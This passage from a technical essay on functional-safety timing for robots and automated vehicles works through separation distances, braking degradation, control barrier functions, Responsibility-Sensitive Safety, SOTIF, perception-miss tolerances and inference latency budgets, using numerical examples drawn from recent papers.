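Two of the inputs look optimistic. Zhang and colleagues chose a hand speed of 0.8 m/s, half the walking speed in ISO 13855, because the workspace is small. They also used a reaction time of less than 0.1 s, but the camera tracks hands only ten times a second, so a hand can move for up to 0.1 s before the next image. Adding 0.1 s to the reaction time raises the distance to 0.46 m, and also raising the hand speed to 1.6 m/s brings it to 0.72 m, about twice the published figure.

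The robot did not always stay even 0.35 m away from hands. Its controller simulates springs that pull the arm towards its goal and push it away from hands. With the weakest springs, hands were too close for an average of 4.6 s in trials lasting over a minute. Stronger, longer-range springs cut this to 0.5 s. A controller that tends to avoid people can reduce violations, but it still needs a separate stop function to enforce the limit.

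### When the brakes weaken

The UR5's stopping time comes from a data sheet, but the stopping time of a humanoid robot that must balance while it stops can depend on a trained policy. Even an ordinary arm eventually falls short of its data-sheet performance. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to show how much the required distance can grow. In its example, a person approaches at 1.6 m/s and a robot moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. In the degraded case, the reaction time rises from 0.20 to 0.26 s, the guaranteed braking falls from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s², and the combined allowance for intrusion and uncertainty grows by 0.10 m.

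| Term | As designed | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Human motion while the robot reacts and stops | 1.12 m | 1.75 m |
| Robot motion during the reaction time | 0.20 m | 0.26 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.25 m | 0.42 m |
| Intrusion and uncertainty allowances | 0.33 m | 0.43 m |
| **Protective separation distance** | **1.90 m** | **2.86 m** |

The required distance increases by 0.956 m. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of this, the slower reaction for 0.156 m and the larger allowance for 0.10 m. The person and the robot close the gap at 2.6 m/s, so each extra millisecond of reaction time adds 2.6 mm. To make up for the weaker braking, the system would have to react 0.27 s sooner, which is impossible because its whole reaction time is shorter than that.

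Suppose the sensor measures a gap of 2.0 m. This exceeds the original requirement by 0.10 m, and dividing that margin by the closing speed gives a time reserve of 0.04 s. Under the degraded conditions, the gap is 0.86 m too short and the time reserve is −0.33 s, so by this calculation even an instant reaction would come too late.

The degraded robot can still work safely if it moves more slowly. At about 0.62 m/s, it needs only 2.0 m. To choose that speed, however, the system must detect that its brakes have weakened. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing measurements from operation with validated limits for each input. They also warn that even if every periodic sample of the gap is acceptable, the gap may not have stayed acceptable between samples.

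### Writing the rule into the controller

Monitoring software usually applies the rule by capping the robot's speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that does this as its baseline. The filter solves the separation formula for speed, assuming that the person always walks straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. With the paper's settings (a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a minimum distance of 0.25 m), the robot may approach at up to 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away. At 0.49 m it must stand still, even if the person is walking away.

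Parma and colleagues instead made the rule a constraint on every command. They measure the person's speed and acceleration and predict the smallest gap that would occur if the robot now made a worst-case stop. Subtracting the minimum distance from that gap gives a value h, which is positive while the robot can still stop in time. A function used in this way is a control barrier function. The controller may choose only accelerations that satisfy

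rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive setting. At their value of 9.65 per second, h may fall by at most 0.97 m/s when it is 0.1 m, and by less and less as it approaches zero. The robot thus brakes progressively and can also leave its planned path a little to make room.

In a simulated run of 15,000 s with recorded human movements, the robot completed 789 laps of a pick-and-place task with the new controller and 41 with the baseline. With the new controller, it reached 93% of the points on its planned path. With the baseline, which cannot leave the path, it reached all of them. A version of the new controller with no limit on detours completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points and swung into the person's workspace.

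The gain in laps came with a loss of safety. In a test on a real robot, h sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person moved faster than the controller had predicted and the arm could not reverse quickly enough. The mathematical guarantee holds only while at least one permitted command satisfies the constraint. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance to allow for prediction errors, which would presumably reduce the number of extra laps. A fair comparison would first increase that distance until the violations stopped.

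### The cost in production time

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) estimated the losses caused by protective stops in a working factory. Two unfenced robot arms insert and solder the cables of electric motors, using learned controllers for the steps that vary from motor to motor. The safety monitor, also a neural network, finds people and objects in laser-scanner data. It slows the robot to 70% of normal speed when something enters an outer zone and stops it when something enters an inner zone.

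To compare safety rules, they replayed recordings made while the robots produced ten motors with workers nearby. Compared with a robot that never slowed down for people, the deployed monitor added 9% to production time, or about 14 s per motor on a normal cycle of 159 s. A conventional rule that stops the robot whenever anything comes within 0.2 m of the table added 23% (about 37 s). A dynamic stop zone, in which a sphere around each part of the arm grows and shrinks with its speed according to the separation formula, added 11% (about 17 s).

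The dynamic zone therefore did slightly worse than the deployed one. This may be because slowing the arm hardly shrinks the zone, whose radius is 0.49 m for a stationary part and grows by only 0.10 m for each extra 1 m/s. Kim and colleagues recommend a dynamic zone for robots with large workspaces, where a fixed zone over the whole area would cause many needless stops.

The 11% may also be too low. The calculation assumes that the arm stops in 0.01 s, but Zhang and colleagues took a stopping time of 0.15 s from the UR5 data sheet. With 0.15 s and the assumed human speed of 2 m/s, the radius of each sphere would grow by 0.28 m and the robot would stop more often. The formula also does not cover a person whom the network fails to detect, because its uncertainty terms allow only for errors in position. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

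### Following distance on the road

A car behind another car has an advantage over a robot facing a person, because the vehicle ahead also needs some distance to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for automated driving that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed in 2017, uses this to define a minimum following distance. It assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it plausibly can. The car behind keeps accelerating throughout its response time, ρ, and then brakes at a rate it can guarantee:

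minimum distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, a is its greatest acceleration during the response time, and b is its guaranteed braking rate. The car ahead has speed u and brakes at up to B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero. Once the gap is smaller than the minimum, the car behind has ρ seconds to start braking at b or harder.

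If the obstacle is stationary and the car does not accelerate, the formula gives the 45.3 m that the car in the earlier braking example needed. For two cars that both travel at 20 m/s, illustrative values are ρ = 0.6 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Case | Minimum following distance |
|---|---|
| Base case | 24.8 m |
| Response time 1.0 s | 36.3 m |
| Car behind can guarantee only 5 m/s² | 32.3 m |
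| Car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 16.5 m |

The extra 0.4 s of response time adds 11.5 m to the required distance. A car at a steady 20 m/s would cover 8 m in that time. The other 3.5 m is needed because the car accelerates for longer and then brakes from a higher speed.

If any of these assumptions fails, RSS no longer guarantees that the car behind will not hit the one ahead. For example, if the car ahead runs into a stationary lorry, it decelerates at far more than 8 m/s². A larger B covers more such cases but lengthens the required gap, and other drivers tend to fill long gaps. Like the machinery formulas, RSS uses fixed limits, whereas a probabilistic margin would accept a small, stated chance of violation.

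The IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, specifies the assumptions that a safety model for automated driving must include about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard a car ahead may brake. It does not require RSS or set values for these limits. Two developers can therefore both follow the standard and arrive at different distances for the same traffic, such as the 24.8 m and 16.5 m in the first and last rows of the table.

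## When the clock starts for a learned controller

A learned controller can drive into a pedestrian while every sensor and processor works as designed, because the network never learned to recognise that person in that light. No fault occurs, so an interval measured from a fault never starts. To set a time limit for such a failure, engineers must choose another event to measure from.

### Harm without a fault

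ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles, covers these cases. Its central term is **functional insufficiency**, which can be a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or a limit on performance, such as a camera with too short a range or a network that misclassifies what it sees. An insufficiency can stay harmless for years until a **triggering condition**, a specific circumstance of a drive, activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition.

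When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one component, the component produces a wrong output. That output, alone or combined with other outputs, can make the vehicle behave hazardously. Harm follows only if someone is in a position to get hurt and no one regains control in time.

ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, meaning design errors. It treats the two separately because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers deviations from it. ISO 21448 adds 34 terms to the ISO 26262 vocabulary, none of which is a time interval.

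An ISO 26262 analysis can leave a risky component without any time limit. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that perception software judges suitable. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the ISO 26262 analysis placed unintended activation below the lowest automotive safety level and required no safe state, so an FTTI would have had nothing to limit. A SOTIF analysis of the same feature found a hazard that could cause severe injuries, and the paper showed how a hidden learning problem could contribute to it.

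### Five possible starting points

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s on an unlit road, and a pedestrian in dark clothing is standing in its lane. The camera takes 10 images a second, and the network should detect a pedestrian from 80 m. With the 0.6 s reaction time and 6 m/s² braking from the earlier example, the car can avoid the collision if it detects the pedestrian at least 45.3 m away. It reaches that distance 1.73 s after coming within 80 m of the pedestrian.

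If the network first detects her in the 18th image, the car stops 0.7 m short of her. If it first detects her in the 19th, the car hits her at 4 m/s (14 km/h). The car also has a monitor that compares the camera's results with radar, which first detects her at 50 m. The table compares five events from which engineers could measure reaction time.

| Starting point | Time in the example | How to measure it | Requirement it could give |
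|---|---|---|---|
| Training leaves a defect | Months earlier | Sometimes by investigation after a failure | No useful time limit |
| Triggering condition arrives | Perhaps 10 s before the first miss, when the car enters the unlit stretch | With a sensor, if the developers know the condition | Time allowed to slow down or hand over control |
| First wrong output | 0 s, at 80 m | Afterwards, from labelled recordings or controlled tests | Longest permitted run of misses |
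| First output after which the fallback can no longer be sure to succeed | 1.7 s, at 46 m | By calculation from speed, distance and braking | Deadline for ending the error |
| Monitor could first notice | 1.5 s, at 50 m | In the car, as it drives | Response time for the monitor and brakes |

Measuring the FTTI from the training defect gives no useful limit, because the car might meet such a pedestrian in the first minute of its first drive or years later. The FTTI is the shortest of these possible times, so it would be close to zero, and no safety mechanism could act that quickly.

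Starting the clock at the triggering condition works better when the developers know the condition and the car can sense it. For example, a light sensor can detect darkness, so the car can slow down before anyone appears. At 15 m/s it would need only 27.8 m to react and stop, so the network could miss the pedestrian for 3.5 s, about twice as long as at 20 m/s. But ISO notes that several conditions can build up gradually. In this example, darkness may have fallen an hour before the dark clothing came into view. Developers also can't start the clock at a condition they haven't discovered.

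Engineers can time the first wrong output precisely in a test because they know where they put the pedestrian. The car cannot do this while driving, because a system that could detect its own miss would already have corrected it. The measured time also depends on the range at which the network is required to detect people. If that range were 100 m instead of 80 m, the clock would start a second earlier for the same collision.

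The point at which the fallback is no longer certain to succeed depends on the car and the road, whichever network is driving. On a slippery road with braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 62 m to react and stop, so it reaches this point 0.9 s after the 80 m mark. The point is more useful as the end of an interval than as its start, because by then it is too late to begin a response.

Starting the clock when the monitor could first detect an error is similar to how the maximum equipment response time proposed for process plants starts. This starting point works for a reactor because a temperature that keeps rising will reach the trip point. A monitor for a learned controller may detect an error late, or never. If the radar first detected the pedestrian at 40 m, the system could still meet a 0.6 s limit on its response, but the car would hit her at 8 m/s. The response limit therefore also needs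 a requirement that the monitor detect the pedestrian by 45.3 m.

The most useful interval runs from the first wrong output to the last moment at which the fallback can still succeed. In the example, this interval is 1.73 s, which limits how long the network may miss the pedestrian before the system commands braking. A correct detection should stop the clock only if it leads to braking. If the software requires three detections in a row, confirmation takes another 0.2 s, and the longest tolerable run of misses falls from 17 images to 15.

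### Why brief errors are often harmless

Many automated cars have a tracker, software that remembers detected objects and predicts their movement, so missing an object in a frame or two need not change what the car does. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many misses one such system could tolerate as it approached a stopped car. Their vehicle travels at up to 11.11 m/s (40 km/h) and scans the road with a laser 10 times a second. It starts braking gently, at 2.01 m/s², when it is 34.7 m from the stopped car, and would normally stop 4 m away from it. In an emergency it can brake at 2.86 m/s².

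The tracker loses the stopped car after nine misses in a row. The vehicle may then stop braking and accelerate at up to 3.02 m/s². In the worst case that Salay and colleagues found, this begins 19.65 m from the stopped car, when the vehicle has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. After 0.48 s of acceleration, the vehicle is moving at 9.4 m/s and is 15.5 m from the car, and it needs 15.4 m for an emergency stop. A little more delay would make a collision unavoidable. At 10 scans a second, 0.48 s corresponds to five misses, so they put the shortest dangerous run of misses at 9 + 5 = 14, while two separate runs of nine would be harmless.

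The limit of 14 applies to a car that the tracker is already following. If a stopped car first came into view at 34.7 m and the detector never picked it up, the tracker would have no earlier detection to work from. By the same figures, 12 misses in a row would then leave too little room to stop. After 1.2 s at full speed, the vehicle would be 21.4 m from the car and need 21.6 m to stop.

Dangerous runs are much more likely if misses cluster than if they are independent. In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames, and Salay and colleagues used a cautious estimate of 6.7%. If misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 in the 55 frames of an approach is about 1 in 87,000. They acknowledge that this assumption suits only typical cars. A detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, where every miss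 comes from a car the detector never recognises, the same 6.7% miss rate would produce a dangerous run in about 1 approach in 15, nearly 6,000 times as often.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found a similar effect in experiments with a car following another vehicle. Collisions depended much more on the length of the gaps between detections than on the overall detection frequency. Even with a low chance of detection, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

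Some later work ignores how long a miss lasts. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) repeat the 9 + 5 limit for a camera detector but count a single missed car in the region ahead as hazardous. They trained several monitors to predict such misses from the weather, the scene and the image quality. A neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of the images. Their own monitor, which uses readable rules, raised false alarms on only 3% of the images but caught none of the hazardous misses. Judging each image separately makes the task harder than necessary, because a monitor for this system only has to catch the misses that persist.

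### From perception errors to collisions

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, made an early attempt to calculate how good perception must be to achieve a chosen collision rate. An error leads to a collision only if it happens in a situation where it matters, so their model multiplies two quantities:

collision rate = rate of perception errors × share of time in dangerous situations

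The model does this multiplication separately for each speed range and type of error, then adds the results. The mean time between failures is one divided by the collision rate. Multiplying assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere, which may not hold if, for example, heavy spray both hides vehicles and makes drivers brake.

Oboril and colleagues used 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways to estimate how often missing a vehicle would be dangerous. They counted a miss as dangerous if the missed vehicle was braking or if the car behind was less than 5 s from hitting it, which was the case about 20% of the time. Human drivers on these roads had one accident with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours, and the model's target was one per million hours. Dividing 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour by 0.2 gives a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour,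 or one every 200,000 hours. From this, they concluded that the error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Oboril and colleagues left false alarms out of this calculation because, in the recorded traffic, a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it lasted more than a second and caused emergency braking throughout. A one-second false alarm at 130 km/h could cause a severe collision only if the next car was less than 20 m behind. The braking rate largely explains the one-second threshold, because they counted a collision as severe if the vehicles' speeds differed by more than 30 km/h, and a car braking at 8 m/s² takes 1.04 s to lose that much speed. Shorter false alarms could still cause minor collisions, and the result applies only to motorway traffic.

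For missed vehicles, the model ignores duration and treats every frame as a new situation. In a trial with 1.4 hours of recordings, a research detector made three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. Counting by frame gives about 12 errors an hour and a severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once would raise the time between collisions to about 2.4 hours. Neither method distinguishes a harmless miss from one that outlasts the time left to act. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that one miss of 500 frames gives the same error rate as 100 misses of 5 frames, and they planned to add duration in later work.

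### Timing in the AI safety documents

The main document on AI in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained models and covers wrong outputs as well as faults. ISO (2024) explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for the document to give detailed requirements. The two older standards still cover hazard analysis, the step that would produce a time limit. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026. On 7 October it registered a project for the first part of a full ISO 8800 series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. That part will define the terms and concepts, so it would be a natural place to define an interval that starts with a wrong output.

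For other industries, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. It is a technical report, which offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements, but engineers should use it together with the applicable functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's German project description for Part 1. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026.

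The process safety time in IEC 61508 may be easier to adapt to learned controllers than the FTTI is, because a dangerous command arguably counts as a failure of the control system even if no component has broken.

Applying the existing methods to neural networks can produce a deadline with no specified length. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) uses the ISO 26262 hazard analysis and treats late perception as a separate hazard. Its safety goal requires perception results to arrive "within safety-critical deadlines", but the paper does not specify how long those deadlines are or when the timing starts.

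*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a car that must recognise stop signs early enough to stop comfortably. The example derives a requirement to detect signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 m, based on the car's speed, its braking and the number of detections the decision software needs. It then converts this requirement, together with limits on false detections and position errors, into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, a standard measure of detector accuracy.

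These conversions drop the time limit. If every approach to a sign contains the same number of frames, a detector that misses one sign in 20 in every frame and always detects the others meets the 95% requirement, and so does a detector that misses one frame in 20 on every approach. The second detector's misses would probably never prevent the car from stopping. To distinguish the two, the specification would also need to limit consecutive misses, based on the distance at which the car must start to brake.

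## What uses up the reaction time in a learned control system

The braking examples so far have assumed a reaction time of 0.6 s. In a real car, several delays make up that time, and some of them vary from moment to moment.

A camera takes images at fixed intervals, so an obstacle that comes into view just after one exposure does not appear in the data until the next. The camera then collects light, reads out the image and sends it to the computer, where the network searches it for obstacles (this step is called inference). Once several images in a row have confirmed the obstacle, the monitor makes its decision on its own cycle, the system switches to the fallback, and the brakes build up force. In total:

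reaction time = wait for an image + exposure + transmission + inference + confirmation + monitor's decision + switching + actuator build-up

The values below are illustrative. They assume 10 images a second and three detections in a row.

| Stage | Typical | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | 50 ms | 100 ms |
| Exposure and readout | 15 ms | 30 ms |
| Transmission to the computer | 5 ms | 15 ms |
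| Inference on the last of the three images | 40 ms | 90 ms |
| Confirmation (two further images) | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Monitor's wait and decision | 12 ms | 25 ms |
| Switching and brake command | 10 ms | 30 ms |
| Brake build-up, as equivalent delay | 150 ms | 200 ms |
| **Total** | **482 ms** | **690 ms** |

The typical delays add up to 118 ms less than the car's 0.6 s limit, but in the worst case the car exceeds the limit by 90 ms. Adding averages gives only the average reaction time, and a large share of responses take longer. If an obstacle comes into view 45 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car stops 2 m short of it with the typical delays but hits it at 5 m/s (18 km/h) with the longest delays. The table assumes that the network detects the obstacle in all three images. If it misses the third, the count starts again, which adds 0.3 s.

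### Delays between the stages

Timing each stage separately and adding the results can still give too low a total, because data often have to wait between stages. *End-to-end Analysis and Design of a Drone Flight Controller* (2018) warns against this mistake. In the table, the monitor needs only 5 ms to decide, but a detection that arrives just after the monitor has started a cycle waits 20 ms for the next one. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024), on a software framework common in robotics, gives a standard upper limit for a chain of tasks that repeat at fixed intervals:

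longest reaction time ≤ sum of (period + worst-case response time) over all tasks

A task's response time includes any interruptions by other tasks on the same processor.

Even a test in which every task runs at its slowest may not produce the slowest reaction. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) describes cases in which one chain reacts later because tasks in another chain finish sooner. This can happen if the early finish lets a task start just before its new data arrive. The task then uses old data and doesn't read the new data until its next run, a full period later. One remedy is to make every task take its worst-case time on every run. This makes the average reaction slower but lets engineers calculate the longest one exactly.

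### Why inference time varies

Neural networks often run on a graphics processor (GPU), which carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. An ordinary processor (CPU) usually controls it. For each image, the CPU detects that the data have arrived, starts the GPU's work, waits for the result and passes it on. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* how the time each step takes can vary. For example, the operating system may be busy with another program, or the GPU's driver software may have other work in its queue. Networks that share a GPU also compete for its memory and data connections, as Nesti and colleagues point out.

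Sinha and colleagues at the GPU maker NVIDIA moved the whole loop onto the GPU and left the CPU to start and supervise it. In a system that shows live camera images on a display, this cut the variation in total delay from 4.83 to 0.66 ms. The variation in the software's share fell from 1.70 to 0.01 ms, so nearly all the remaining variation came from outside the software.

A GPU can be more predictable than a CPU when other programs are using the CPU. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) compared the same kind of image classification on both while other programs kept the CPU busy. At 75% load, the average time on the CPU rose from 14.5 to 73.7 ms, while the GPU stayed at about 10.6 ms. Accuracy hardly changed, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the fivefold increase in CPU time.

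Controlling fusion machines, which hold hot plasma in magnetic fields, can require responses within about a millisecond. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) ran a network on a CPU core shared with four other demanding programs, and the network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Moving the inference to a GPU only reduced the misses to 18,937, presumably because the program that controlled the GPU still had to share the core. Giving the control program real-time priority, so that the operating system ran it first, solved the problem in both cases.

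The same work found that a processor can be slower under a light load. One network took 89 microseconds per run at 1,000 runs a second but 228 microseconds at its intended rate of 400, because the core slowed down when it was less busy. A bench test at the higher rate would have understated the delay by more than half.

### Worst-case execution time and the largest measured delay

The **worst-case execution time** (WCET) of a program is the longest it can take on given hardware, for every possible input and every state in which the hardware might start. Engineers can calculate an upper limit from the program's possible paths and a model of the processor. This is hard for a GPU, because manufacturers publish little about how it schedules its work. A test, by contrast, gives a lower limit, since the program took at least that long once and may take longer under conditions that the test did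 not include:

largest measured time ≤ true WCET ≤ calculated upper limit

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that slows or stops an industrial robot when a camera shows a person too close. A large language model helps turn a safety standard into precise rules at the design stage, but it does not run while the robot works. Instead, two identical low-cost computers each run a small detector. Over 10,000 inference cycles in three scenes, the average delay from image capture to decision was 35 to 40 ms. The longest measured delay, which the paper calls the worst-case execution time (WCET), was 57.7 ms and occurred in the simplest scene, with one worker in plain view.

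| Stage, one worker in plain view | Average | Longest measured |
|---|---|---|
| Image capture and preparation | 7.5 ms | 24.6 ms |
| Inference | 25.1 ms | 39.1 ms |
| Position calculation and safety rule | 2.4 ms | 12.0 ms |
| **Whole chain, as measured** | **35.0 ms** | **57.7 ms** |
| **Sum of the three stages** | **35.0 ms** | **75.7 ms** |

The three stages never reached their measured maximum times in the same cycle, but the measurements don't rule that out. A cautious designer would therefore allow at least 75.7 ms. Even that is not a proven limit, because each stage could take longer than its measured maximum.

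At 35 ms each, 10,000 cycles take less than six minutes. If the cycles are independent and conditions stay the same, the next one has a 1 in 10,001 chance of exceeding the largest so far, so the robot would exceed its supposed worst case about once every six minutes. Huang and colleagues conclude that their limits effectively eliminate the risk of late braking, but a test this short cannot show that.

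An overrun of this size would matter little in practice, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 9 cm in 57.7 ms and 12 cm in 75.7 ms. The treatment of braking leaves a larger gap. The measured delay excludes braking, so the safety rule adds 1.5 times the robot's longest braking distance. That covers the robot's own movement, but the rule has no separate term for the person's movement while the robot brakes. During a stop of 0.3 s, the person would walk another 0.48 m.

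Huang and colleagues also caused faults on purpose. The system detected a stalled AI accelerator in 2 ms and restarted it in 0.3 s. It took 38 ms to detect a drop in supply voltage and 52 ms to detect the loss of the regular signal that each computer sends the other. Recovery from either fault took about 40 s because a computer had to restart. During the restart, the other computer keeps protecting people but has no backup.

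Sensor faults took 2.01 s to detect because the designers had set a 2 s threshold to avoid reacting to brief disturbances. In that time a person can walk 3.2 m. The threshold is acceptable only if the second computer has its own working sensor.

### Policies that output several actions at once

Many recent robots use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually predict a chunk, which is a sequence of future actions, and the robot carries out some of it before the model processes another image. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives an example in which inference takes 100 ms and the robot starts a new action every 20 ms. The image is 100 ms old at the first action and 20 ms older at each later one. The motors receive 50 commands a second, but none of them reflects anything that happened after the image was taken.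 *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) notes that if the model runs on a remote server, communication makes the image older still by the time the robot acts.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out how this affects reaction time. Let I be the time for inference, including communication, and E the time the robot spends on the actions it uses from each chunk. In the simplest arrangement, the robot finishes those actions and then stands still until the next chunk is ready. In the alternative, called asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still moving. The best case is an event just before the model receives an image, and the reaction then takes I in either arrangement. An event just *after* the image has to wait for the next one:

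longest reaction, stopping to compute = 2I + E

longest reaction, asynchronous = I + E

An event is equally likely at any point in the cycle, so the average reaction time is halfway between the shortest and longest. Lu and colleagues report averages for π0.5, a widely used model, on two GPUs, with 30 actions a second and as few actions per chunk as the hardware allows. The longest times in the table follow from their formulas.

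| Method | Faster GPU: average | Longest | Slower GPU: average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping to compute | 170 ms | 260 ms | 622 ms | 940 ms |
| Asynchronous | 130 ms | 180 ms | 470 ms | 637 ms |
| FASTER | 112 ms | 162 ms | 372 ms | 505 ms |

A model like π0.5 normally refines all the actions in a chunk over about ten steps before the robot can use any of them. FASTER completes the first action after one step and sends it to the robot while the model refines the rest. This reduces reaction time only modestly on the faster GPU. Every figure in the table assumes a constant inference time. The number of actions per chunk can affect reaction time far more. If the robot stopped to compute and used all 50 actions of a long chunk, its longest reaction time on the faster GPU would be 1.83 s.

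A shorter delay does not always make the robot better at its task. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of π0.5 on a robot arm that picked cubes from a conveyor belt. With ten actions per chunk, versions that stopped to compute succeeded in 20% of trials, while asynchronous ones succeeded in 60 to 75%. But FASTER did no better than a slower method that joined successive chunks more smoothly. One trained version hardly moved during the first few actions of each chunk, so when it replanned too often, it kept repeating the slow start and barely moved at all. Most of these comparisons rest on 15 to 20 trials, so small differences are weak evidence.

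A safety function should avoid this delay. The monitor needs its own sensor data and the ability to interrupt a chunk at any point, so that it can trigger a stop without waiting for the model's next image.

### Earlier detection or faster inference

A larger model usually takes longer to process an image, but it may recognise an obstacle from further away. Sharma and colleagues compared an on-board detector with a cloud detector in their emergency-braking simulation, in which a car, a truck and a motorcycle each approached a stationary obstacle from about 300 m away at 20, 40 and 60 mph. On board, a medium-sized detector took 95 ms per image on a low-power computer of the kind found in robots. In the cloud, the largest detector of the same family took 29 ms on a powerful GPU. The researchers then added network delays, using round-trip times they had measured to an Amazon data centre, which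 had a median of 22 ms.

The cloud version detected the obstacle almost 20 m earlier than the on-board version. At 40 and 60 mph, the on-board version often stopped near or inside the zone the researchers counted as unsafe. Faster computing explains little of the 20 m difference. The cloud version took 51 ms in total, 44 ms less than the on-board version, and a vehicle at 60 mph (26.8 m/s) travels only 1.2 m in 44 ms. The other 19 m or so, which takes 0.7 s to cover at that speed, presumably came from the cloud version's larger model recognising the obstacle in earlier images.

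That suggests that better accuracy can save more time than slower inference adds, but the experiment did not test this directly, because the larger model also ran on a faster computer. On board, inference would have taken 126 ms, which the researchers ruled out because a new image arrives every 100 ms. If the model had run there anyway, using every second image and requiring three detections, it would have lost up to 0.1 s waiting for an image, 0.2 s in confirmation and 0.03 s in inference. At 60 mph that is about 9 m, less than half of the 20 m lead, so the larger model could still have been ahead.

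The 20 m lead may not hold in general, however. It narrowed with smaller obstacles, such as a pedestrian. The two versions also began braking at similar points when the network delay rose to between 55 and 65 ms. At 60 mph, the car travels only 1.2 m in an extra 43 ms, which is too little to erase a 20 m lead, so the lead was probably much smaller in some runs.

Under that slower network, a fast truck braked inside the unsafe zone. With the slowest 1% of network delays, trucks failed even at 40 mph. Other jobs running on the cloud GPU also caused violations at 60 mph. The simulation did not cover lost connections, so a car that relied on the cloud would still need an on-board detector as a fallback.

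The on-board computer also had little time to spare, since it took 95 ms to process each image and a new one arrived every 100 ms. Sharma and colleagues estimate the average delay, including queueing, as τ/(1 − Fτ), where τ is the inference time and F is the number of images per second. This gives 1.9 s. The formula assumes that images arrive at random times, whereas a camera delivers them regularly, so the queue would normally be empty. One slow inference could still cause a long backlog. If a single image took 195 ms, the next would start 95 ms late. Gaining only 5 ms per image, the computer would need 19 images, or 1.9 s, to catch up. Huang and colleagues avoid this by discarding any waiting image when a newer one arrives.

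### When a safe stop needs a working controller

Cutting the power makes most industrial machines safe, but it makes a walking humanoid robot fall over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, studied this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid that carried small cubes between two workstations in a cell of 3 m by 1.5 m. A light curtain guards the open side. When somebody crosses it, a certified safety controller sends a stop command by radio, and the robot's balancing policy has to bring it to a steady stand and keep working for the robot to stay in that safe state.

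The time budget records the source of each value. Specified values come from data sheets, configured values are system settings, and measured values come from tests.

| Step | Time | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | specified |
| Safety input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | configured |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | measured |
| Radio link delivers the command | 30–39 ms | measured |
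| Radio link times out and triggers a stop | at most 192 ms | configured |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 ms | measured |
| Robot comes to a balanced stand | 300–1,000 ms | measured |

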